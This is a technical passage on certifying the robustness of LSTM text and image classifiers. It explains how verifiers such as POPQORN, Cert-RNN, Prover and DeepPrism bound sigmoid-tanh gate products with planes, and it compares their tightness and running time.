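Ryou and colleagues show that $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ has this twisted shape everywhere. Writing $g$ for the product, with subscripts for its second derivatives, they get

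$$
g_{xx}\, g_{yy} - g_{xy}^2 = -\big(\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))\big)^2 < 0 .
$$

A negative value means that the surface is a saddle at that point, bending upward in one direction and downward in another. A tangent plane therefore crosses the surface at the point of contact, so it cannot serve as an upper bound the way the tangent line did for the sigmoid.

By the same test, the other surface, $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, is a dome around $x = 2$, $y = 1$, a bowl around $x = 2$, $y = -1$, and a saddle in between at $y = 0$. A single rectangle can contain all three. The surface as a whole is therefore neither convex nor concave, and Ryou and colleagues note that the best planes for it have no closed-form solution. Finding the lower plane means solving for six unknowns at once: the plane's three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point on the rectangle, and a multiplier that enforces the constraint.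 In 2025, Lin and colleagues still treated these products as the key challenge in over-approximating an LSTM.

Ko and colleagues point out that horizontal planes at the surface's highest and lowest values are always valid, but these only reproduce interval bounds. Finding better planes requires solving an optimisation problem or carefully dividing the problem into cases, and the verifier must repeat this work for every product. Du and colleagues used LSTMs with 32 hidden units on film reviews averaging 23 words. With three products per unit per word, that makes 3 × 32 × 23 = 2,208 products, each needing two planes. A simple recurrent network of the same size has 736 tanh curves and no products. For the 128-unit classifier of Alzantot and colleagues, a 200-word review would involve 76,800 products.

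A simple method is to relax the sigmoid and tanh separately and then bound the multiplication, but each stage adds error. According to Du and colleagues, this triples the error for $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ and doubles it for $\sigma(x)\cdot y$. They suspect that multiplication errors, amplified from word to word, explain why their LSTM for film reviews had an average certified radius of 0.0080 while a simple recurrent network had 0.0207.

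The paper's results on handwritten digits make that explanation less certain. The digits were split into at most seven frames, and the LSTM had the larger certified radius in four of the five pairs of networks with the same number of frames and hidden units. This would fit the explanation if the errors from bounding multiplications need many steps to build up, as they could over a 23-word review. It would fit equally well if the film-review LSTM really is more fragile, because a certified radius depends on both the network's actual robustness and the size of those errors.

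### Factors that depend on the same inputs

So far $x$ and $y$ could take any values in their rectangle. In a real cell they are linked, because all three gates and the candidate are computed from the same previous hidden state and the same word. The forget gate and the old cell state are also linked, because the gate depends on the previous hidden state, which was computed from that cell state. Ko and colleagues call the tight coupling of the gates cross-nonlinearity.

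In an extreme case, a single number $v$ between −1 and 1 is the input to both factors, so the gate product is $\sigma(v)\cdot\tanh(v)$. This product ranges from about −0.207, near $v = -0.89$, to 0.557, at $v = 1$. Interval bounds treat the factors separately. The sigmoid lies between 0.269 and 0.731 and the tanh between −0.762 and 0.762, which gives a range of −0.557 to 0.557 for the product. The lower limit is much too low because it combines the sigmoid at $v = 1$ with the tanh at $v = -1$, and no single $v$ gives both values. The empty corner of the substitution box was likewise a combination of coordinates that no word had.

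Planes recover part of what intervals lose. One valid lower plane for $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ on the whole square is

$$
-0.199 - 0.176\,x + 0.205\,y .
$$

Setting $x = y = v$ reduces the plane to $-0.199 + 0.029v$, which never falls below −0.228, close to the true minimum. But the plane must also pass beneath the corner at $x = 1$, $y = -1$, which cannot occur when $x = y$, and this lowers it elsewhere. At $v = 0$ the true product is 0, but the plane gives −0.199. By the earlier corner argument, no valid plane can be higher than −0.176 there.

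Du and colleagues criticise POPQORN for relying on interval arithmetic, which does not preserve the correlation between variables. This criticism is a little too harsh, because POPQORN's planes are linear in both inputs and substitution can recover the correlation between them, as it did above. However, POPQORN chooses its planes over a full rectangle, including the corners. Cert-RNN represents its sets by zonotopes, which preserve linear relations between variables, but it also expands each two-dimensional zonotope to a rectangle before choosing the planes.

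If a verifier keeps linear expressions instead of intervals, as in the earlier score-gap example, adding them introduces no error. The product of two linear expressions is no longer linear, so for a gate product this method can reduce the error but not eliminate it.

### Which difficulties other networks share

Wrapping affects deep feed-forward networks too. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses layers that each apply a random rotation or reflection, with no activation functions. With $n$ neurons per layer, interval bounds grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ at every layer. For 32 neurons that is 4.5 per layer, or about 3.5 million over ten layers, whereas the tightest box around the true output is only 4.5 times as wide as the input box. In both kinds of network, bounds also loosen when they approximate curved activations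 and when they ignore the dependence between terms in a sum.

A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, while an unrolled LSTM has one for every word in the text. Each of those layers also takes in another perturbed word embedding.

Attention, the central mechanism of transformers, avoids this growth in depth. All the words enter at the first layer, so a longer text makes the network wider, not deeper. But attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the input. It computes a weight for each pair of words from the product of two input-dependent vectors, then multiplies a third input-dependent vector by that weight. Bounding these products is therefore a problem for transformers too, as is the dependence between their factors. Ryou and colleagues expect their way of finding planes to extend to transformers.

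Xie and Alanwar prove that interval bounds on a recurrent network lose no extra precision from step to step when each number in the state is multiplied only by its own non-negative factor, and that factor depends on the input but not on the previous state. Mamba, a recurrent design for long texts, and minGRU, a simplified GRU, both work this way. In ten trained models of this kind, lengthening the preceding text from 256 to 4,096 words changed the median looseness of the bounds by factors of only 0.69 to 1.06, although the bounds were still loose, at 508 to 178,000 times the true sensitivity. An LSTM's cell state comes close to this form, since each unit is multiplied by its own forget gate, which lies between 0 and 1. But the theorem does not cover LSTMs, because their gates also depend on the previous hidden state.

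## Bounding the gate products with planes

For each gate product, a verifier starts from a rectangle of possible inputs, $l_x \le x \le u_x$ and $l_y \le y \le u_y$. It then needs one plane below the surface and one above it:

$$
A_l\,x + B_l\,y + C_l \;\le\; f(x,y) \;\le\; A_u\,x + B_u\,y + C_u \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \text{ in the rectangle.}
$$

Here $f$ is either $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ or $\sigma(x)\cdot y$. Any six coefficients that satisfy these inequalities keep the verifier sound, even if the planes are far from the surface. Finding close planes quickly is hard, because verifying one review takes thousands of them and the rectangles change with every sentence and perturbation size.

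Four verifiers for LSTMs bound the gate products with planes in different ways. POPQORN searches for each plane by gradient descent, and Cert-RNN computes it from formulas. Prover (Ryou and colleagues) solves a small linear program. DeepPrism (Lin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) changes the quantity that this program minimises. Lin and Hong's refinement method, also from 2026, handles recurrent networks without gates, so it supplies no planes for products.

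### A rectangle with many best planes

The toy cell of Ryou and colleagues contains a product $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ with $x$ between 0.4 and 1.6 and $y$ between 0.23 and 0.77. Their lower plane for it is $0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01$. These are the heights of the surface and the plane:

| Point (x, y) | Surface | Lower plane | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.23) | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.004 |
| (1.6, 0.23) | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.008 |
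| (0.4, 0.77) | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.007 |
| (1.6, 0.77) | 0.538 | 0.428 | 0.110 |
| (1.0, 0.5), the centre | 0.338 | 0.280 | 0.058 |

Checking the four corners of the rectangle is enough to prove that the plane is valid. When $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the surface bends downward along every line parallel to either axis. Subtracting a plane doesn't change that, so along each such line the surface's height above the plane is smallest at one of the ends. The smallest height over the whole rectangle is therefore at a corner.

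The paper gives a different range for $y$, from −0.79 to 0.62, which cannot be right. At $x = 1.6$, $y = -0.79$, the plane's height is −0.289 and the surface's is −0.548, so the plane would be above the surface it is meant to bound from below. The range calculated from the cell's weights is 0.23 to 0.77.

A plane's average height over a rectangle equals its height at the centre, which is also the average of its heights at two opposite corners. The surface has heights of 0.188 and 0.387 at the opposite corners (1.6, 0.23) and (0.4, 0.77), so no lower plane can have an average height above 0.288. Prover's plane averages 0.280, and most of the shortfall comes from rounding its coefficients to two decimals.

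Any valid plane that touches the surface at those two corners reaches the limit of 0.288, and it can still pivot around the line between them. Pivoting one way ends at a gentle plane, which also touches the surface at the lowest corner. Pivoting the other way ends at a steep plane, which touches it at the highest corner instead:

$$
\text{gentle: } 0.044x + 0.467y + 0.010, \qquad \text{steep: } 0.126x + 0.648y - 0.163 .
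$$

Both planes, and every plane between them, are equally close to the surface on average. Ryou and colleagues print a rounded version of the gentle plane. This plane is much tighter near the lowest corner, where the steep plane is about 0.1 below the surface, and much looser near the highest corner. Which plane is more useful depends on how the rest of the network uses the product, which can't be determined from the rectangle alone.

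The surface has a height of 0.338 at the centre, so the upper plane must be at least that high there. Any valid pair of planes is therefore at least 0.050 apart at the centre, which gives a standard for judging the methods below.

### Searching for each plane

In POPQORN, Ko and colleagues choose a plane by constrained optimisation. The unknowns are the plane's coefficients, and the plane must stay on its side of the surface over the whole rectangle. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients.

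The method works for any continuous function of two variables and needs no analysis of the surface's shape, so Ko and colleagues could also apply it to GRUs, whose gates multiply different quantities. But Ryou and colleagues point out that its gradient descent isn't guaranteed to converge or to find the best plane. A poor plane weakens the certificate, but the certificate is still valid as long as the constraint holds.

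The main drawback is the running time. The verifier runs a separate search for the upper and the lower plane of every product, and it repeats these searches whenever the rectangles change, which happens at each step of the binary search for a certified radius. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 images split into four frames, and a day for images split into 14. That is about 4 minutes of one processor's time per image with four frames and 23 minutes with 14.

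POPQORN replaces each product with tilted planes and carries the resulting linear expression back to the input. Du and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute its looser bounds to interval arithmetic, though they describe it correctly, as "propagating linear bounds", when they introduce their experiments. A fair comparison is between the ways the two methods choose their tilted planes.

### Parallel planes from formulas

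Cert-RNN replaces the search with formulas and represents the possible values of each neuron by a zonotope. Each quantity is a central value plus multiples of shared error terms, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. For example, if $p = 1 + 0.1e$ and $q = 2 + 0.1e$, then $q - p$ is exactly 1 because the error terms cancel. Interval arithmetic would only place it between 0.8 and 1.2.

Adding quantities and multiplying them by fixed weights keeps them in this form without any loss. For a gate product, Du and colleagues use two parallel planes,

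$$
A\,x + B\,y + C_1 \;\le\; f(x,y) \;\le\; A\,x + B\,y + C_2 .
$$

Each product then becomes a plane midway between the two bounding planes, plus its own new error term of size $(C_2 - C_1)/2$. The bounding planes have to be parallel because a single error term has the same size everywhere in the rectangle. Du and colleagues aim to make this size as small as possible.

They first give a coarse version, Cert-RNN-Pre, which encloses the sigmoid and tanh separately and then bounds the product of the results. For two factors $p$ and $q$ with ranges $[l_p, u_p]$ and $[l_q, u_q]$, the best parallel planes have a simple formula. The slope in $p$ is the midpoint of $q$'s range, the slope in $q$ is the midpoint of $p$'s range, and the distance between the planes is

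$$
C_2 - C_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_p - l_p)(u_q - l_q).
$$

Subtracting the two sloping terms from $pq$ leaves $(p - m_p)(q - m_q) - m_p m_q$, where $m_p$ and $m_q$ are the midpoints of the ranges of $p$ and $q$. The first term is largest at one pair of opposite corners of the rectangle and smallest at the other, and the difference is half the rectangle's area. In the earlier example, with a gate between 0.4 and 0.6 and a second factor between −1 and 1, this difference is 0.2. By the corner argument, 0.2 is the smallest possible gap, so no planes can do better for the multiplication alone.

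The looseness comes from bounding the activations first. The sigmoid, tanh and the multiplication each add an error term, which is what Du and colleagues mean when they write that the error triples. For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ there are two terms, because $y$ needs no activation. The total width doesn't necessarily triple, however. On the worked rectangle, the sigmoid adds about 0.007 to the distance between the planes, tanh 0.018 and the multiplication 0.049, even if the ranges of both factors are exact. The total is 0.074, about 50% more than the minimum of 0.050.

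The full version of Cert-RNN bounds $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ in one step, so it adds only one error term. The bound has nine cases, because the ranges of $x$ and $y$ can each lie above zero, below zero or on both sides of it. Some cases are mirror images of others, and some split further according to which slope is larger. For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, three cases are enough because the sigmoid is always positive, so only the sign of $y$ matters.

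On the worked rectangle both ranges are positive. In that case the formulas make the planes parallel to both diagonals of the surface, meaning the two lines in space that join its heights at opposite corners:

$$
A = \frac{(\sigma(u_x) - \sigma(l_x))\,(\tanh(u_y) + \tanh(l_y))}{2\,(u_x - l_x)}, \qquad
B = \frac{(\sigma(u_x) + \sigma(l_x))\,(\tanh(u_y) - \tanh(l_y))}{2\,(u_y - l_y)} .
$$

This gives slopes of 0.085 and 0.558, exactly halfway between those of the gentle and the steep plane. The lower plane is therefore one of the best by average distance. The upper plane is about 0.054 above it, close to the minimum of 0.050, so requiring the planes to be parallel barely loosens the bounds on this rectangle.

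The surface in this case is concave along each axis but not in every direction, though Du and colleagues describe it as concave. They set the height of the upper plane so that it touches the surface, but two points in the rectangle have the required slopes. The plane that touches the surface at about (1.48, 0.64) is a valid upper bound. The plane that touches it at about (0.61, 0.39) cuts through the surface and lies below it near (1.48, 0.64) and at the lowest corner. A program that solves for the point of contact has to check which one it found.

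The formulas are also simpler than they could be in some cases. When $y$ can be positive or negative, the planes for $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ are flat in the $x$ direction, so they don't capture how the product varies with the gate. This works well when the range of $y$ is symmetric around zero, but not when it is lopsided. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their planes may not always be the tightest. They choose planes that minimise the new error term, while the best planes would minimise the range of the resulting zonotope.

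In the published table for $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, the slopes in one case include tanh, which doesn't occur in that product. This is apparently a copying error. Wrong slopes would loosen the bounds but would not by themselves make the verifier unsound, because the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are meant to move the planes clear of the surface whatever the slopes are.

### A linear program followed by a shift

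Prover returns to optimisation, but it turns the problem into one that standard software can solve exactly. Ryou and colleagues want the lower plane with the smallest volume between it and the surface, subject to staying below the surface at every point. That is an infinite number of constraints. They therefore pick random points $(x_i, y_i)$ in the rectangle, 100 in their experiments, and solve

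$$
\min_{A,B,C}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( f(x_i,y_i) - (A x_i + B y_i + C) \big)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad A x_i + B y_i + C \le f(x_i,y_i) \text{ for each } i .
$$

The values $f(x_i, y_i)$ are fixed numbers, so the objective and the constraints are linear in $A$, $B$ and $C$. The resulting linear program has only three unknowns, so it is quick to solve. A second program with the inequality reversed gives the upper plane.

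The resulting plane may still cross the surface between the sampled points. On the worked rectangle this is almost certain, because the best planes touch the surface at corners and random points almost never fall exactly on a corner. Prover therefore computes the smallest value of

$$
F(x,y) = f(x,y) - (A x + B y + C)
$$

over the whole rectangle and adds it to $C$. If the plane was 0.01 too high somewhere, the smallest value is −0.01 and the plane moves down by that amount. If it was too low everywhere, the same step raises it until it touches the surface.

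This shift makes the method sound only if the minimum is exact. A smooth function on a rectangle takes its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where its slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. For $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, write $s = \sigma(x)$ and $t = \tanh(y)$. The slopes of $F$ are zero when

$$
s(1-s)\,t = A \qquad \text{and} \qquad s\,(1 - t^2) = B .
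$$

On an edge with fixed $x$, only the second equation matters, and it is a quadratic in $t$. On an edge with fixed $y$, only the first matters, and it is a quadratic in $s$. In the interior both must hold. Eliminating $t$ leaves one equation of degree four:

$$
s^4 - (2+B)\,s^3 + (1+2B)\,s^2 - B\,s - A^2 = 0 .
$$

Prover evaluates $F$ at the corners and at every solution inside the rectangle, then takes the smallest value. The other product, $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, is easier because its surface is a saddle everywhere, so $F$ has no minimum in the interior. $F$ is also linear in $y$ along the edges with fixed $x$. The minimum is therefore at a corner or at a solution of $s(1-s) = A/y$ on one of the two edges with fixed $y$.

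Ryou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the volume between the plane and the surface approaches its minimum as the number of sampled points grows. POPQORN has no such guarantee. The theorem covers only one product at a time, so a plane that minimizes this volume may still give a worse bound on the class scores than another plane with the same or a larger volume.

This can easily happen in the worked rectangle. The plane affects the sum in the linear program only through its height at the average of the sampled points. As more points are added, that average approaches the centre, where the gentle and steep planes are equally high. With a finite sample, the average is slightly off-centre. The program selects the gentle plane if the average falls on the side of the lowest corner, and otherwise the steep one. Ryou and colleagues use this sensitivity by sampling different parts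 of the rectangle to get several candidate planes, which they combine in a later step. One candidate they list for this product, $0.13x + 0.63y - 0.17$, is approximately the steep plane.

### Volume and tilt

Lin and colleagues criticise Prover for choosing the upper and lower planes separately. The solid between the two planes has a rectangular base and four vertical sides, and they call it a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the base times the distance between the planes at the centre, so DeepPrism can use that distance as its objective instead of a sum over random points.

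This makes the objective exact. The central distance is the height of the upper plane minus the height of the lower one, and each constraint involves only one plane, so minimising the volume for both together gives the same planes as minimising it for each separately. Lin and colleagues also note that Prover's average distance approaches the central distance as the number of sampled points grows. A linear program can enforce only a finite number of constraints, so the planes still need a final shift or an equivalent check to guarantee soundness.

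The real change is a second term in the objective, which favours a small surface area. For a given volume, the four sides of the prism have a fixed total area, so only the areas of the top and bottom can vary, and these are larger when the planes tilt more. Their exact formula contains square roots, which a linear program cannot handle. DeepPrism instead measures how far the height of each plane at the corners differs from its height at the centre:

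$$
\alpha\,\big(z^{u}_c - z^{l}_c\big) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{k=1}^{4} \Big( \big|z^{u}_k - z^{u}_c\big| + \big|z^{l}_k - z^{l}_c\big| \Big).
$$

Here $z^u$ and $z^l$ are the heights of the upper and lower planes, $c$ marks the centre and $k$ runs over the corners. Lin and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the surface area that both grow with the tilt sum. These limits make the sum a reasonable substitute for the area, but they don't guarantee that a smaller sum means a smaller area.

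A penalty on tilt can break ties between planes, like the one for the rectangle in the worked example. The tilt sum is about 0.50 for the gentle plane and 0.70 for the steep one, so DeepPrism should select the gentle plane. Lin and colleagues argue that less tilted planes give narrower ranges for the class scores.

The weight $\alpha$ determines whether the penalty only breaks ties or also outweighs closeness to the surface. Lin and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and chose 0.674, which gave the largest average score gap. On the worked rectangle, the published formula returns the gentle plane only when the weight is above 0.8. At 0.674 it returns roughly

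$$
0.044x + 0.097y + 0.095 .
$$

This plane is valid, but its height at the centre is only about 0.188, which is 0.15 below the surface, compared with 0.05 for the gentle plane. It barely reflects how the product rises with $y$. Such planes would probably weaken a verifier, especially for small perturbations, where the surface over each rectangle is almost a plane, but still sloped. DeepPrism's results on images are nevertheless better than Prover's, so its code may scale the two terms differently from the printed formula.

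### Tightness and time on images

Researchers usually compare LSTM verifiers on MNIST images of handwritten digits, again cut into sequences of frames. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the perturbation changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$.

Ko and colleagues compared POPQORN's certified radii with the size of the changes an attack needed to cause an error. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units and every frame allowed to change, the average certified radius was 0.0202 with four frames, 0.0165 with seven and 0.0099 with 14. The attack needed average changes of 0.2546, 0.2635 and 0.3148, so the ratio grew from about 13 to 16 and then 32. The true radius lies between the two figures, and the attack's may be well above it because the attack put more weight on causing an error than on keeping the change small. Still, the certified radius halved while the attack results gave no sign that the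 networks had become more fragile. Bounds that loosen from frame to frame would produce this pattern.

Du and colleagues ran both versions of Cert-RNN and POPQORN on the same networks, allowing one frame to change at a time and taking the smallest radius over the frames. These are the averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden units:

| Frames | Radius, POPQORN | Radius, coarse Cert-RNN | Radius, full Cert-RNN | Minutes, POPQORN | Minutes, coarse Cert-RNN | Minutes, full Cert-RNN |
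|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0132 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 0.90 | 2.66 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0132 | 0.0176 | 150.00 | 2.47 | 8.42 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0071 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 7.61 | 29.24 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 20.82 | 90.99 |

The gain in speed is large at every length. Full Cert-RNN is 17 to 19 times faster than POPQORN. (The paper's text gives a factor of 23 for the first network, but the times in its table give 17.6.)

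The gain in radius is less consistent, at 23% with one frame, 20% with two, 2% with four and 4% with seven. The one-frame result is also a poor test of a recurrent network. Du and colleagues label their models by number of layers, which in these experiments appears to mean the number of frames, so this LSTM reads the whole image in one step. Error can't build up across steps, and if the cell state starts at zero, as it usually does, the forget gate has no effect. The results for four and seven frames are more relevant to text classifiers, which read dozens of words. In those two cases, the formulas are much faster and certify nearly the same radius.

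Du and colleagues measured the improvement in radius in their abstract, from 0.0084 to 0.0157, on a simple recurrent network with two frames and 32 hidden units. That network has no gate products, so better planes for bounding them cannot explain the improvement. Their significance tests also cover only simple recurrent networks.

The coarse version shows that bounding each product in one step matters. It is three to four times faster than the full version, but its radius is smaller than POPQORN's in every row. With seven frames it certifies only 55% of the full version's radius, compared with 71% for one frame. The additional error terms evidently reduce the radius more over longer sequences.

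Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on an LSTM with seven frames and 32 hidden units, using only ten images because POPQORN was so slow. Prover certified larger radii for every frame, and both verifiers certified smaller radii for early frames than for late ones. For changes to the first frame, which affect every later step, Prover took an average of 65 seconds per image with one plane on each side and 348 seconds when it combined several planes. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

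In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, Prover is the baseline. The table gives the number of images certified out of 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.012$, with one upper and one lower plane per product:

| Frames | Hidden units | LSTM layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
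| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism certifies more images than Prover in every row, from 7 more for the wider networks to 39 more for the network with seven frames. It takes only slightly longer, averaging 1.79 seconds on the first network compared with 1.47 for Prover. Some of the improvement may come from tuning. If Lin and colleagues chose the weight of 0.674 using the same images, the comparison favours DeepPrism.

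The size of the improvement also depends on the perturbation. At $\varepsilon = 0.012$, Prover fails to certify about half the images for some of these networks, so modestly tighter bounds can certify many more. On two collections of spoken words, the numbers of recordings certified by the same two methods never differed by more than three out of 100. Speech classifiers also square their inputs and take logarithms before the LSTM, and better planes for gate products cannot reduce the errors from those steps.

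Radii from different papers are not directly comparable. For an LSTM with four frames and 32 hidden units, Ko and colleagues report a POPQORN radius of 0.0202 with all frames changing, while Du and colleagues report 0.0093 with only one frame changing. On the same network and images, the one-frame radius would be at least as large as the all-frame radius, because allowing more frames to change cannot increase the radius. Each group trained its own network, and the radii differ more between these networks than between any two verifiers in the comparisons above.

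DeepPrism's advantage over Prover largely disappears once both verifiers combine several planes for each product and tune the mixture for each sentence or image. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the combination step, which makes each individual plane matter less.

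## Carrying the bounds through a whole sentence

To certify a sentence, a verifier has to choose bounding planes at each word in order, because the rectangle for each gate product depends on bounds from earlier words. It then combines all the planes into one linear bound on the score gap.

### From the first word to the last

The verifier first unrolls the LSTM into $T$ copies of the cell, one per word. At the first word, the initial hidden and cell states are known constants, usually zero, so every gate input is a linear function of $x_1$ alone. If $x_1$ can move within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the exact range of a gate input is its value at the original word, plus or minus $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the matching row of weights.

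These ranges form the rectangle for the input gate and the candidate, and the planes for their product bound the new cell state $c_1$. The ranges of $c_1$ and of the output gate's input form the next rectangle, whose planes bound the hidden state $h_1$.

At the second word, the gate inputs depend on both $h_1$ and $x_2$. Ko et al. and Ryou et al. bound them by back-substitution, because taking a separate interval for each entry of $h_1$ would bring back the wrapping effect. They replace $h_1$ by its planes and then $c_1$ by its planes, until the bound contains only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and only then compute a range. They repeat these steps at every later word.

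After the last word, the verifier treats the score gap in the same way. When it has worked back as far as word $t$, the bound has the form

$$
z_y - z_k \;\ge\; \mu_t^{\top} h_t + \nu_t^{\top} c_t + \sum_{s > t} a_s^{\top} x_s + d_t ,
$$

where $\mu_t$, $\nu_t$ and the $a_s$ are vectors of coefficients and $d_t$ is a constant. To move back one word, the verifier replaces each entry of $h_t$ by a plane in the output gate's input and $c_t$. It then replaces each entry of $c_t$ by planes in the other gate inputs and $c_{t-1}$. The gate inputs are exact linear functions of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, so substituting them loses nothing. The result has the same form, one word earlier.

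A lower bound on the gap uses the lower plane for each quantity with a positive coefficient and the upper plane for each quantity with a negative coefficient.

The toy cell of Ryou and colleagues shows the arithmetic. Its input $x$ lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and $h_2 - h_1$ must be positive. Write $i$, $g$ and $o$ for the inputs to the input gate, the candidate and the output gate. In the first unit all three equal $x$, and in the second all three equal $0.5x + 1$. Using the lower plane for $h_2$ and the upper plane for $h_1$ gives

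$$
h_2 - h_1 \;\ge\; 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.09\,o_1 - 0.66\,c_1 - 0.13 .
$$

Because $c_2$ has a positive coefficient, we replace it with its lower plane, $0.07\,i_2 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.09$. Because $c_1$ has a negative coefficient, we replace it with its upper plane, $-0.04\,i_1 + 0.38\,g_1 + 0.25$. The expression now contains only gate inputs, and writing them in terms of $x$ gives $-0.036x - 0.057$. Its smallest value on the range is about −0.10, at $x = 1.2$, so the proof fails. (The published figure is −0.11, presumably because of rounding.) In a longer sentence, the gate inputs would also contain the hidden state from the previous word, and the substitution would continue.

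### From coefficients to a certified radius

At the start of the sentence, only the word embeddings and a constant $d$ remain. For balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around all the words, the smallest value has the same closed form as the upper bound given earlier, with the last term subtracted:

$$
z_y - z_k \;\ge\; d + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^{\top} x_t \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|a_t\|_q , \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .
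$$

Here $x_t$ is the original embedding, and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. For a word with coefficients (3, −4), the last term is $7\varepsilon$ when the ball is a cube and $5\varepsilon$ when it is round.

In POPQORN, Ko and colleagues bound each class score separately, which can be much looser than bounding the difference between scores. Suppose a word's coefficients are (3, −4) in the bound on the true class and (2, −3) in the bound on a rival. Over a cube, the separate bounds lose $7\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$, or $12\varepsilon$ together. Subtracting first leaves coefficients of (1, −1) and a loss of only $2\varepsilon$. Prover bounds the difference, so some of its advantage over POPQORN may come from this rather than from better planes.

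The coefficients $a_t$ depend on $\varepsilon$, because a larger $\varepsilon$ widens the rectangles and changes the planes. The verifier therefore needs a binary search to find the certified radius, and it must rerun the whole procedure for every $\varepsilon$ it tries. If the coefficients were the same for every $\varepsilon$, it could simply divide the bound at the original sentence by $\sum \|a_t\|_q$. Locating a radius between 0 and 0.1 to within 0.0001 takes ten rounds of halving. Stopping early is safe, since any $\varepsilon$ that passed is certified.

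### Longer sentences

The number of planes grows in proportion to the number of words, but back-substitution grows faster. Bounding the gate inputs at word $t$ means going back through $t - 1$ copies of the cell, and the final score gap goes back through all $T$. Counting only these, the verifier passes through $T(T+1)/2$ copies: 10 for four words, 105 for 14 and 20,100 for a review of 200 words. (Cert-RNN's zonotopes avoid this by moving forward through the sentence once, but they pick up new error terms at every word.)

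Measured times grow at a rate between the two. POPQORN took about six times as long for 14 frames as for four, a 3.5-fold increase in sequence length. When tuning its planes, Prover took 14.5 seconds per image at four frames and 32.1 at seven.

The certified radii also shrink, as POPQORN's results for cubes showed. Ko and colleagues call time steps "layers", so their "14 layers" are 14 frames read by one LSTM, not 14 stacked LSTMs. Besides the attack, they ran CLEVER-RNN, which estimates the radius by the simple division above. It uses the steepest gradients found by sampling instead of proved coefficients, so it gives no guarantee. These are the averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden units, with every frame allowed to change. The first two columns of results are for cubes, and the last three give the ratio of the attack's perturbation size to the certified radius.

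| Frames | Certified radius | CLEVER-RNN estimate | Ratio, cube | Ratio, round ball | Ratio, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 31.8 | 15.3 | 11.1 |

The ratio grows by a similar factor in all three norms. For $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, the published radii are per frame, and the frames get smaller as their number rises. When the radii are converted to a total over the image, the certified amount falls by about half from four frames to 14, as it does for $p = \infty$, while the CLEVER-RNN estimate rises by 60%. This supports the earlier explanation that the bounds loosen from frame to frame.

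A word's position matters as well as sentence length. Ko and colleagues certified LSTMs that read a handwritten digit as a series of pen movements. They allowed one point to move at a time and found that later points tended to have larger radii, which they explain by the fact that moving a late point changes less of the digit's shape. Ryou and colleagues attribute the same pattern in their image experiments to the verifier, because approximation error at the first frame passes through every later step. Both effects are probably at work. In one drawing of a "1", the starting point had a relatively large radius, which accumulated error alone would not produce.

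The effect of the number of hidden units on the radius is less clear. For four frames, Ko and colleagues report 0.0202 with 32 units and 0.0218 with both 64 and 128. The attack also needed larger changes on the wider networks, so these may be more robust. Lin and Hong tested radii up to 0.1 on networks with 16 to 128 units. On plain recurrent networks with rectified linear units and eight time steps, their basic verifier failed somewhere in that range for 43 of 50 images at the smallest width and for all 50 at the two largest. For LSTMs that read the image in one step, however, failures fell from 44 to 16 as the width rose from 4 units to 32. Width changes both what a network learns and how many terms the verifier has to bound, and none of these experiments separates the two effects.

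### Tuning a mixture of planes

The cheapest way to repair a failed proof keeps the same rectangles and changes only the planes.

For each gate product, Prover computes five candidate planes below the surface and five above. In each set, one plane comes from sampling the whole rectangle, and the other four come from sampling the triangles on either side of each diagonal. Ryou and colleagues require every candidate to be valid over the whole rectangle, even if its samples come from only one triangle. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the verifier can adjust the weights within those limits without risking soundness.

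It chooses them by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the score gap. Each round runs back-substitution with the current weights, computes how the bound responds to each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The search stops as soon as the bound is positive, or after 100 rounds. Each rival class needs its own search, so a speech classifier with 35 classes needs 34 searches.

In the toy cell, the candidates for $h_2$ were copies of the gentle and steep planes described earlier. The search put about 31% of the weight on the gentle plane and 69% on the steep one. This weighting and similar changes to the other products gave the bound of 0.01 that completes the proof.

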